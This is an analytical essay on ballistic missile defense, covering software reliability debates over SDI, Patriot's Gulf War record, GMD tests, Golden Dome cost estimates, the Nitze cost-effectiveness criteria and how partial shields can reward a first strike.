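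His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. Making a bridge beam slightly thinner makes the bridge slightly weaker, but a small mistake in a program can make it fail completely. A large program also has too many possible states for anyone to check them all. Programmers therefore test a program under realistic conditions, release it, and correct the mistakes that users find. During the Vietnam War, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried military computers, and the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter.

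SDI's programmers could not test their software against a realistic nuclear attack beforehand, and a real one would be over before they could correct anything. They would have to base the software on assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, and Soviet engineers could change both on the day of the attack. The attack might also destroy some of the computers and communication links, and nobody could predict which.

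Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence to help. In the AI of the time, programmers often wrote down the rules that human experts used, and he pointed out that there might be no human experts at telling warheads from decoys in flight. He also doubted that mathematical proofs could replace testing. The proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, though in 2009 researchers in Australia proved the correctness of an operating-system kernel of nearly 9,000 lines. His other objection, that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, still holds. No proof can show that an enemy's decoys will look as the specification assumes.

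SDI officials answered that they could use computer simulations for tests they could not stage. Commander Offutt, the program's deputy director for battle management, told the New York Times (1985) that such simulations would allow realistic testing. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This is true, but Parnas's objection was mostly practical. A simulation includes only the decoys and tactics its programmers have thought of.

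The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, gave a more detailed reply in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). Its members believed engineers could develop the necessary software within several years if they changed the design of the whole defense. They criticized contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an addition that would account for less than 5 percent of the cost. They preferred a loosely coordinated system, in which small groups of satellites made most decisions independently. They argued that close coordination, such as preventing two weapons from shooting at the same target, would improve performance by only about 20 percent and make the software much harder to test.

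The Eastport group accepted that the defense could not be tested at full scale short of war, but replied that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles, which the government trusted anyway. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent to hit in a war, because a fault in one missile does not usually cause a fault in another. Engineers could judge a loosely coordinated defense in the same way, by testing its parts. They could also feed simulated attacks into the system after it was in orbit.

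This reply depends on failures being independent. Suppose an interceptor has a 20 percent chance of missing. If the misses are independent, the chance that four interceptors all miss the same target is 0.2⁴, or about 0.2 percent. But if the 20 percent is the chance that the enemy has found a decoy that fools every interceptor, there is a 20 percent chance that they all miss, however many are fired. Loose coordination prevents a fault in one satellite from spreading to the others, but it does not help when every satellite contains the same mistake.

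Parnas and the Eastport group also judged SDI by different standards. Parnas took Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete literally, which would require extreme confidence in the software. The Eastport group did not expect the first deployments to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, which a defense can do even if nobody fully trusts it.

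In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment came closer to Parnas's view, finding a significant probability that a deployed system would fail catastrophically the first time it had to fight. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* made the stronger claim that such a failure was likely. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, continued to recommend the Eastport group's solution.

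### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

Patriot, a regional missile defense, was first used in combat against ballistic missiles during the Gulf War. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and television viewers saw Patriots explode near the Scuds. Officials at first said Patriot had destroyed every Scud it engaged.

According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, Patriot's claimed success rate fell from 100 percent during the 1991 Gulf War to 96 percent in testimony afterward, and then to 80, 70 and 52 percent. The Army eventually said it had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed 25 percent of the warheads it targeted.

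Much of the confusion came from the way the missile worked. The Patriots of 1991 exploded near their targets and sprayed metal fragments, so viewers saw an explosion whether or not the Scud survived. Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" when the missile exploded near the point where the target should have been. But the fuse could set off the explosion at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to destroy a warhead. At six times the distance, roughly one thirty-sixth as many fragments hit the target, because they spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance. Iraq's modified Scuds also broke apart as they fell, and at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots went after debris or false targets.

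The Army's evidence from the ground was poor. One study assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless somebody found damage on the ground, although some units never looked. A single engineer surveyed the damage in Saudi Arabia, reaching the sites days or weeks later, often after people had filled the craters. GAO's Davis (1992) told Congress in *Operation Desert Storm* that in several cases Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet of these reports said he had never intended it as an analysis of Patriot's performance. The Army also paid Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, $520,000 to help evaluate the results.

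GAO's later review, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of success, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 percent of engagements. It found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close, in another 16 percent. The true success rate could be higher than 9 percent, because a lack of evidence does not prove a miss, but nobody had collected the data needed to determine it.

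Experts disagreed about how often Patriot missiles had intercepted Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied videotapes of about 25 engagements and concluded that nearly all the Patriots had missed by hundreds of meters. Peter Zimmerman of CSIS replied that a video camera records only 30 frames a second, and a Scud moves so far between frames that even a successful interception can look like a miss. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, defended the Patriot by arguing that dozens of Scuds had fallen on inhabited areas without causing the expected devastation. However, the House committee noted that some Scuds had broken up and failed to explode properly even when no Patriot had engaged them.

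The committee thought President Bush and the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had probably believed what they said. It also warned that the exaggeration could be dangerous, because troops in a later war might rely on protection they did not have.

Patriot also provided a small test of Parnas's argument. On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes the software fault that kept the battery there from firing. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it could not store the number 0.1 exactly in binary, so each count was wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous operation, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels at about 2,000 meters per second, so the radar searched for it almost 700 meters from its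 true position.

Every battery with the same software would have made the same mistake if it had run long enough. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Engineers had already adapted Patriot to Iraq's faster Scuds within a week of the invasion of Kuwait, and they changed the software twice more once the fighting began. They had time for these later changes because the war went on for weeks. Designers of a strategic defense would discover such a fault during the attack the system was built to stop, too late to correct it.

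### Ground-based Midcourse Defense in tests

GMD hit its target in 12 of 21 intercept tests between 1999 and December 2023. These hits showed that an interceptor could find and ram a warhead in space, which had long been doubted. They are weaker evidence of how GMD would perform in an attack, because the tests were easier in several ways.

Test crews knew roughly when and from where the target would launch. Only two targets, in 2017 and 2019, had the range of an ICBM. In the 2019 test, the crew fired two interceptors at one missile. The first hit the warhead, and the second hit the most threatening object that remained. In a war, crews would be expected to fire four or five interceptors at each possible warhead. No test has involved several incoming missiles at once. Some targets have released decoys, but there is no public evidence of a test against decoys that an opponent had designed to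 defeat the system.

Optimistic estimates of GMD's performance assume that failures are independent, as the Eastport group's reply to Parnas did. If each interceptor has a 9 in 21 chance of missing, independently of the others, the chance that four all miss is (9/21)⁴, or about 3 percent. This gives the 97 percent success rate that President Trump cited in 2017. But GMD's failures have not always been independent. Engineers traced a missed interception in December 2010 to vibration in a guidance unit. Every kill vehicle of that design had the same weakness, so firing four of them would not have solved the problem.

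Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, wrote that no American system has shown it can intercept even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They do not expect GMD, even with planned improvements, to be reliable against more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures over the next 15 years. Lamb and Grego are physicists and longtime critics of missile defense. Supporters can reply that an unproven defense against a North Korean missile is still better than none, but this is a weaker claim than a 97 percent success rate.

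### Why regional defenses have done better

Regional missile defenses have improved greatly since 1991. The newer Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3, destroys its target by hitting it, so an explosion in the sky is better evidence of success than it was with older Patriots. In early testing, the PAC-3 hit 10 of 11 targets in basic development tests but fewer than half in tests meant to resemble combat, according to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003). In May 2023, a Ukrainian crew used a Patriot to shoot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia had described as impossible to intercept.

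From October 2023, American destroyers in the Red Sea shot down drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, which did not hit a US warship. In June 2025, Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel's military said it stopped 80 to 90 percent of those it tried to intercept, and the missiles that got through killed about 30 people. These figures come from the defender, as Patriot's did in 1991, but they are easier to believe because heavy damage in a crowded city is hard to hide.

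A similar success rate would not be enough against nuclear warheads, each of which can destroy a city. Regional interceptors also mostly face slower missiles and often hit them inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are of little use.

Frequent combat has helped as well. Crews in Ukraine and Israel have faced the same kinds of missiles hundreds of times, and engineers have had months to study the results. Their opponents learn too. According to Ukrainian Air Force figures, the share of Russian ballistic missiles intercepted fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September, after Russia changed how its missiles maneuvered near the end of their flight. Ukraine could adjust after a bad month, but a country under nuclear attack would not have time to do so.

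### Why exaggerated claims lasted

Claims about Patriot were discredited within about a year because Scuds had landed and people could examine the craters. Claims about strategic defense, whether from its builders or its critics, can last for decades because the nuclear attack that would test them has never happened. A government cannot stage such an attack on itself to test its defenses, whereas defenders of a computer network can hire people to attack it.

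Tests could provide some of the missing evidence if the targets behaved like enemy missiles. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* compares missile defense with reaching the moon and splitting the atom, and points out that the moon and the nucleus "did not hide, run away, or shoot back." Engineers have good reasons to begin with targets that don't do these things either. Such tests are misleading only when officials present a hit as proof that the defense would work in war.

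Outsiders often cannot tell whether a missile defense works as claimed because much of the work is secret. GAO had to remove dates and performance figures from its public account of the X-ray laser. When Woodruff's complaints became public, Energy Secretary John Herrington said the dispute should be "fought out inside the lab," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Some secrecy is necessary, since an enemy who knew how a kill vehicle recognizes a warhead could design a better decoy. But secrecy also makes weak claims harder to challenge, because the people who can see the evidence usually work for the program.

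The Army and Raytheon built Patriot and then helped to judge how well it had done. People who evaluate their own system may be honest and still be too generous. The corrections came from auditors, congressional researchers and academics, who had no stake in Patriot's success. The auditors also had a right to see the records.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, like earlier missile defense programs, has already promised more than its plans cover. In May 2025 President Trump said that its success rate would be "very close to 100 percent." His order covered every adversary, but the Pentagon's plan gives priority to defending against strikes on the country's leaders and attacks by rogue states, according to the Arms Control Association's report on the first public details, which General Guetlein gave on September 17, 2026.

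Even a small attack would be difficult to stop. Lamb and Grego note that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 ICBMs with several warheads each, and that a limited strike by Russia or China could involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. A single missile launched by accident could carry as many as ten warheads, enough to use up nearly all of GMD's interceptors even without decoys.

The program's milestones so far have been tests of parts of the system. The first large tests checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The Eastport group would probably have approved of starting with these. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that GMD's replacement interceptor has passed two important tests, but that motor problems delayed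 it by 18 months.

In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first of four milestones for space-based interceptors. They passed it in ground tests, which involved sending data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrating propulsion systems, though the requirements varied by company. Flight tests begin in 2027. To pass the next milestone, a company must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The Space Force will pay $126 million for this, plus $40 million to the first company to do it. Reaching a fixed point is much easier than hitting a missile that is still accelerating.

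The Pentagon has kept most of the design secret. Guetlein says outside cost estimates are far too high because the estimators do not understand the design. In August 2026 David Mosher, who directs national security analysis at the Congressional Budget Office, said the Pentagon had refused his office's requests for briefings that could have informed its cost estimate.

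## Whether defense can keep pace with offense at the same cost

An interceptor that usually hits its target can still be a bad investment if an attacker can add warheads for less than it costs the defender to stop them. In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser in the Reagan administration, addressed this concern by setting two conditions that any SDI missile defense would have to meet before the United States deployed it.

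The defense first had to be able to survive an attack on itself. Otherwise, Time quoted Nitze as saying, "the defenses would themselves be tempting targets for a first strike." It also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that an addition to the defense had to cost less than the offense needed to cancel it. Nitze admitted that these standards, which the biography *America's Cold Warrior* calls the Nitze Criteria, were "demanding."

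The second condition compares the cost of adding more defense with the cost of adding enough offense to offset it, rather than each side's total spending. Suppose a defender spends $1 billion on interceptors that can stop ten more warheads. If ten more warheads would cost the rival $2 billion, it would have to spend twice as much as the defender to restore its position, so it has a reason to negotiate instead. If they would cost $200 million, the rival can restore its position for a fifth of what the defender spent. It will be tempted to do so every time the defender adds interceptors, and both countries will end up with more weapons.

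Nitze's wider plan depended on defenses passing this test. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, he wanted ten years of deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then a period in which defenses played a growing part, and perhaps eventually no nuclear weapons. A week later Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, wrote in a private note that the Soviets were arguing that SDI would instead force them to build more missiles. A cost-effective defense would have made that threat expensive to carry out.

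The test works best for rivals with similar budgets. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, so the United States could spend ten dollars to offset each dollar North Korea spends and still keep up. It could not do this for long against China. The size of the cost disadvantage therefore matters, as well as which side has it.

### Fifty warheads

Suppose an enemy launches 50 warheads, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. If the defender fires four interceptors at every warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. The defender uses 200 interceptors, and on average about three warheads get through. The chance of stopping all 50 is 0.9375⁵⁰, or about 4 percent.

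Firing nine interceptors at each warhead, 450 in all, would raise the chance of stopping every warhead to about 91 percent. But if the attacker doubles its force to 100 warheads, the original 200 interceptors allow only two shots at each, so a quarter of the warheads get through and the average number of explosions rises from three to 25.

Decoys are cheaper than warheads. If nine convincing balloon decoys accompany each of the 50 warheads, the defender has 500 objects to shoot at and needs 2,000 interceptors to fire four at each.

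American prices give a rough estimate of the cost. The American Physical Society group puts GMD's existing interceptors at about $70 million each and an additional ICBM at about $20 million, based on the American Minuteman III. Firing four interceptors at one more single-warhead missile would then cost $280 million, or 14 times as much as the missile. If the defense also had to fire four at each of nine decoys, the total would be $2.8 billion. North Korea may pay more for a missile than the United States does, and mass production could make interceptors cheaper, but these differences would have to be very large to make the interceptors cost less than the missile.

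Like the optimistic estimates of GMD's performance, the 50-warhead calculation makes the defense look better by assuming that interceptors fail independently. If the 50 percent is instead the chance that a single countermeasure defeats every interceptor, the defender stops all 50 warheads half the time and none the other half. A perfect defense is then more likely, but the average number of warheads that get through rises from three to 25.

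A defender could save interceptors by firing one at a time and stopping after a hit, a method called "shoot-look-shoot." If each shot has a 50 percent chance of hitting and the limit is four shots, the average number fired at each warhead falls from four to 1.875. But crews have to know whether each shot has destroyed the warhead. The American Physical Society group found that, as of 2025, GMD had never tried this method in a test and did not appear to have sensors that could reliably confirm a warhead's destruction.

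The attacker may not need to exhaust the interceptors, because some of the radars that GMD relies on are within reach of North Korea's shorter-range missiles. Without those radars, the interceptors would have a harder time finding the warhead. A defense that fails Nitze's first test in this way can lose much of its value to a few cheap missiles.

### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of position

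Interceptors in orbit could avoid the decoy problem by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning. But satellites in low orbit cannot stay above one place, so the defender has to buy a constellation to have a few in range.

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, estimate how many. An interceptor's reach, r, is roughly its speed multiplied by the time available, which is the missile's burn time minus the time the defender takes to detect it and fire. The interceptor can therefore cover an area of πr². The satellites have to patrol a band around the Earth with an area of 4πR² sin L, where R is the Earth's radius and L the highest latitude they must cover. Dividing the second area by the first, and multiplying by n, the number of missiles launched together, gives the size of the constellation:

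N = 4nR² sin L / r²

If four North Korean missiles each burn for 100 seconds and the defender needs 30 seconds to fire, an interceptor has 70 seconds to reach its target. At 4 kilometers per second, it can travel 280 kilometers in that time. Only about one in 1,400 interceptors is close enough at any moment, so the defender needs about 5,650 to have one in range for each missile. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the interceptors' reach, so a short delay increases it substantially. If the defender takes 45 seconds to fire instead of 30, it needs more than 9,000.

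North Korea has no missile that burns out so quickly. Lair and colleagues chose this example to show how much burn time matters. The American Physical Society group made separate estimates for two missiles that North Korea has tested, the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 and the faster-burning, solid-fueled Hwasong-18. The group assumed the defense would not try to protect Alaska or the northernmost cities of the other states.

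| Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit, with no time to decide | Interceptors in orbit, with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The group estimates that the 5,500 interceptors needed against a salvo of ten Hwasong-15s would cost $100 billion to $180 billion, not counting replacements. That is $10 billion to $18 billion per missile in the salvo, or 500 to 900 times the $20 million cost of adding one. The group rounds this to 1,000. It also acknowledges that commercial rockets and mass-produced satellites could cut the cost by a factor of ten or more. After a tenfold cut, the defender would still pay 50 to 90 times as much as the attacker.

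In 1990 Edward Teller and the physicist Gregory Canavan reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small orbiting interceptors that would each find their own targets, would be cost-effective at the margin against Soviet SS-18s. Lair and colleagues use their method but dispute the assumption that an SS-18 would take about 600 seconds from launch to release its last warhead. They calculate that its engines burned for 245 to 264 seconds, and they expect a missile to have released most of its warheads within another 100. Cutting the time available for interception from 600 seconds to 360 makes the required constellation about three times as large.

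The physicist Richard Garwin also objected at the time that the Soviet Union could respond with single-warhead missiles that burned for only 100 seconds, giving up some payload for a shorter burn. A defense that is cost-effective against an enemy's current missiles may thus no longer be so once the enemy replaces them.

The results still vary a great deal with the target. Lair and colleagues estimate that the United States would need about 2,600 interceptors, at an initial cost of $11 billion, to cover a field of 34 Sarmats, the heavy liquid-fueled missiles that Russia is developing to replace the SS-18. This estimate assumes that interceptors can strike as late as 100 seconds after the engines stop. For China's densest field, with 110 silos for faster-burning missiles, they estimate about 27,000 interceptors and $118 billion, plus almost $24 billion a year for replacements. Both estimates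 favor the defense by assuming that each interceptor costs $1.3 million before launch, the lowest figure they found, and that none misses.

### The price of Golden Dome

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a missile defense matching President Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60 percent of that would pay for interceptors in space, which could engage ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time.

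According to CBO, as quoted in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, taking two shots at each of ten missiles requires 20 interceptors within reach, and keeping 20 within reach requires 7,800 in orbit. At altitudes of 300 to 500 kilometers, thin air drags the interceptors down, so each lasts only about five years. The United States would have to buy roughly 30,000 interceptors over two decades, at an average of $22 million each. Cheaper rockets would save little, because CBO had already assumed a launch price below today's, and launches made up less than 5 percent of the cost of the space layer.

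CBO's design also includes 180 interceptors at three GMD sites and 192 smaller ones at four other sites, but CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have. The estimate for the space layer may be optimistic. Lair and colleagues infer from CBO's numbers that CBO allowed only about 15 seconds between a missile's launch and the interceptor's firing, which would leave people practically no time to decide.

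General Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over the next decade. CBO's figure averages about $60 billion a year and his averages $18.5 billion, so the different time periods explain only part of the gap. In May he told a conference that CBO was "not estimating what we're building." Breaking Defense (2026) reported his complaint that CBO had taken old technology and multiplied it to cover the whole country. Defense One (2026) reported that he also said CBO had never asked about the design.

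*Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that CBO's David Mosher said the Pentagon had refused his office's requests for briefings. He doubted that a briefing would have changed CBO's estimate, because CBO had priced the president's order and not Guetlein's plan. Both figures could therefore be roughly right, but for different systems. CBO suggested that the Pentagon might be planning a more limited defense or expecting other parts of the military budget to pay for some of it. An outside analyst told Defense One that $185 billion would buy "an incremental improvement" over today's defenses but not an impenetrable shield.

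Nitze's question was about the cost of stopping the next missile, which neither total gives. If CBO's constellation grew in proportion to the attack, stopping an eleventh missile would require 780 more satellites, costing about $17 billion before replacements. Guetlein has acknowledged that space-based interceptors may be unaffordable.

### When more spending favors the defender

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the cost ratio between offense and defense can change as both sides spend more, and that in some contests it moves first toward the attacker and then toward the defender. More spending on both sides therefore does not always help the offense. They question the common practice of describing the balance as one fixed ratio, which implies that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defense, $6 million would beat a $2 million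 defense.

Defense can gain more than offense when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because the attacker can go around it. Walling the other half costs the same but adds far more protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the expense, and in 1940 Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

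Their model of software works similarly. Suppose a program has 100 undiscovered flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search for them at random. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has not found. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (100 − D)/100 usable flaws. When each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable flaws. That number rises to 25 when each finds 50, falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and reaches zero when each finds all 100.

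The model leaves out some of the defender's problems by assuming that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. In practice, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers introduced them. But the two sides may use similar automated tools and so find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defenders win in the end if a fully protected point can resist attack and the defender can eventually protect every point. They doubt that missile defense can meet the second condition. They consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Its crew would have to fill the air with interceptors to block every path to the ship, and the interceptors would get in each other's way.

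Without that wall of interceptors, the average number of missiles that hit their targets is A(1 − P)^(D/A), assuming every missile that gets through hits. Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors and P each interceptor's chance of success. With 50 missiles, 200 interceptors and a 50 percent chance, about three missiles get through, as before. Doubling both forces lets about six through, and doubling them again lets through twelve or thirteen. The percentage that gets through stays the same when both forces grow by the same factor, so the damage grows with the size of the attack.

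Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about drones. Defensive drones could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and fight several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might be able to block every path to it.

### What tips the balance

The cost of stopping each additional attack depends heavily on whether the defender can reuse the same defense. An interceptor can be used only once, so the defender's costs rise with every warhead and every decoy. A software patch protects every computer that installs it, however many times an attacker tries the same flaw, so stopping repeated attempts costs the defender almost nothing. The attacker has to spend money to find another flaw.

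A single constellation of orbiting interceptors can defend against launches from different places and at different times. The same satellites pass over every country in the band they patrol, and the American Physical Society group calculates that about 200 seconds after a salvo, others will have moved into place. The defender needs a larger constellation only for missiles that leave the same area at nearly the same time, but an attacker can choose to launch them that way.

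The value of a defense also depends on how much harm each leak does. If a defense stops 94 percent of 50 warheads, the three that get through would be a catastrophe for cities, but the result would be excellent for a field of missile silos, because enough missiles would probably survive to retaliate. Similarly, in the software model, when each side has found 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has a 99 percent chance of knowing the one that the defender missed. The defender has gained very little if a single flaw is enough to cause a disaster, but if each flaw only lets a thief rob a few accounts, the expected losses are 96 percent lower than when each side had found 50.

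An attacker who can choose the weakest point can make much of a defense irrelevant. Suppose a country spreads 200 short-range interceptors evenly among 20 cities, each able to protect only the city beside it. If an enemy sends all 50 of its warheads to one city, they face ten interceptors, and the other 190 are out of range. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) avoids this problem because it intercepts warheads in space and covers the whole country from two sites.

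An attacker can also choose a different route. Putin has suggested that Russia's Sarmat missile could reach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding many American radars, and a country could fire short-range missiles from ships off the American coast. To defend against these attacks, the United States would have to pay for more sensors and interceptors while maintaining those that cover the north.

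## When an effective defense makes nuclear war more likely

The argument that missile defense is destabilizing applies mainly to defenses that work at least partly, since one that rivals know to be useless would leave deterrence much as it was. A defense that works even partly could save many lives in a nuclear war and still make the war more likely, because it protects its owner best when the owner strikes first.

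### How a partial shield rewards the first strike

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have 1,000 warheads each. If either attacked by surprise, it would destroy 80 percent of the other's warheads. State A also has a shield that can stop 180 warheads.

| | Warheads that reach A without the shield | Warheads that reach A with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| B strikes first with its full force | 1,000 | 820 |
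| A strikes first, and B retaliates | 200 | 20 |

The shield stops 180 warheads whichever side strikes first. If B strikes first, that is 18 percent of the attack, and A is still ruined. If A strikes first, it is 90 percent of the warheads B has left. Moric describes this use of a defense after a first strike as "mopping-up."

A's leaders are most tempted to strike first when they think war may be coming. If they attack, they can expect 20 warheads to hit A. If they wait, they can expect 820 if B attacks and none if it doesn't. Judged only by the expected number of hits, striking first looks better if they think the chance that B will attack is above 20/820, or about 2.4 percent. Without the shield, the threshold would be 200/1,000, or 20 percent.

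B has no shield, so its threshold is still 20 percent. But B's leaders can do the same arithmetic, and they now have more reason to think A will attack. They might put their missiles on a higher state of alert or fire at the first sign of an attack. A's leaders would see these preparations and become more worried, even if neither government wanted a war.

Giving B the same shield would not solve the problem. In *Star Wars* (1986), the record of a debate about SDI, John Pike, a critic of the program, said that if both sides had leaky defenses, the one that struck first could greatly limit the damage from retaliation. Lionel Abel objected that two equal shields should leave the sides equal. They would be equal, but in this example each side would receive 20 warheads if it struck first and 820 if the other side did. Another participant, George Chapline, questioned whether anyone had made the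 case against leaky defenses rigorously.

The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on these assumptions:

- The enemy can find and attack every warhead, and the victim does not fire before the attack lands.
- The shield survives, and it stops 180 warheads however large the attack is and whatever decoys come with it.
- Both governments know all of these numbers in advance.
- The shield protects cities, and the retaliation is aimed at them.
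- Leaders are willing to consider accepting 20 nuclear explosions.

### Submarines, uncertainty and shields over silos

Submarines change the result most. Suppose each side keeps 400 of its 1,000 warheads at sea, where the other cannot find them. A's first strike destroys 80 percent of B's 600 land-based warheads, leaving B with 120 on land and 400 at sea. The shield stops 180 of these 520, and 340 reach A. The threshold for striking first is now about 41 percent with the shield and 52 percent without it, so the shield matters much less. The shield would matter more if A learned to track the submarines, with AI or by other means.

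Uncertainty also discourages an attacker. If A's strike destroyed only 60 percent of B's original force and the shield stopped half as many warheads as expected, 310 would reach A instead of 20. But the same uncertainty can make B afraid, because its planners have to consider errors in the other direction. If A's strike destroyed 90 percent, B would have 100 warheads left, and the shield could stop them all.

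The size of the effect also depends on how the shield fails. A shield that stopped 90 percent of any attack would let through 100 of 1,000 warheads or 20 of 200, and the threshold would stay at 20 percent, the same as without a shield. A shield with a fixed number of interceptors lowers the threshold because only a large attack exhausts it.

Suppose A uses its 180 interceptors to guard missile silos instead of cities. B aims one warhead at each of A's 1,000 silos, which hold one warhead apiece. The interceptors stop 180, and the other 820 destroy 80 percent of their targets, or 656 silos. A keeps 344 warheads, compared with 200 if its silos were undefended, so B has less to gain from attacking. A has no new reason to attack, because the 200 warheads B would have left after A's strike would all still reach A's undefended cities.

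The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argues that the lack of defenses is the root cause of crisis instability, because unprotected land-based missiles invite attack. That is a good argument for defending silos, but it does not show that defending cities would be equally safe. A rival may also doubt that a silo defense will stay limited to silos, especially if its radars could guide interceptors protecting the rest of the country.

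### The security dilemma

B's fear of A's shield is an example of a wider problem, which Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) analyzes. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a state often cannot protect itself without threatening other states. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any country's coast and cut it off from its colonies. Other countries had reason to worry whatever the British government intended. Even a government that trusts its neighbor's present leaders cannot be sure about their successors.

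Jervis, a political scientist, argued that the dilemma is milder when a state could survive misjudging its neighbors. If it could withstand a surprise attack, it can wait to see what a rival does; otherwise, it may feel it has to act on the first ambiguous sign. The dilemma's severity also depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. He combined the last two conditions into four possible worlds.

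| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive forces look like offensive ones** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis gives them reason to strike first. | States still alarm one another, but they can respond slowly and with restraint. |
| **Defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and an aggressor's buildup gives warning, but an attack may succeed. | States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. |

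Europe during the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War came close to the top left world. Jervis thought the top right world resembled most of history.

Telling the two kinds of forces apart can be difficult. An aggressor may fortify one border to free its army for an attack across another, even though fortifications seem defensive because they cannot move into another country. In 1936 the German foreign minister told an American diplomat that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would start to rethink their foreign policies, because France could no longer march in to help them.

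Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". In Jervis's sense, a missile that can only destroy cities is defensive, because firing it first would invite ruin and it serves mainly to threaten retaliation. A missile defense around cities is offensive, because it could free its owner from the threat of retaliation. Jervis noted that some supporters of arms control therefore opposed missile defenses around cities but favored them around missile fields. He considered missile submarines especially reassuring. Those of the 1970s were probably not accurate enough to destroy many military targets, and they were not the main weapon for hunting other submarines, so one side could build more without endangering the other side's.

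The Critical Threats Project's *It's MAD to Forgo Missile Defense* takes the opposite view, calling missile defense "among the most unequivocally defensive military systems one can imagine" because nobody can attack with it. That fairly describes a ground-based interceptor, but Jervis's point is about what else its owner could do once it was in place.

A strong defense does not always make peaceful intentions easier to recognize. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defense has the advantage, every state has reason to choose defensive forces, even one with aggressive plans. A rival therefore learns little from that choice, and a peaceful government has to make larger concessions to prove its motives.

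### Good defenses on both sides

In a 1984 article, *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*, the political scientist Charles Glaser doubted that the superpowers would be safer even if both could block a nuclear attack almost completely. One reason was that such a balance would be fragile. Ten more warheads make little difference when each side can already land 500 after absorbing the worst possible attack, but if neither side can land any, the first to get ten through could threaten the other without fearing retaliation. Both sides would have to work constantly to keep their defenses ahead of new weapons.

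Glaser also thought conventional war between the superpowers might become more likely if neither feared it would turn nuclear. Even so, a world of good defenses would not necessarily be worse, since a nuclear war there might kill far fewer people.

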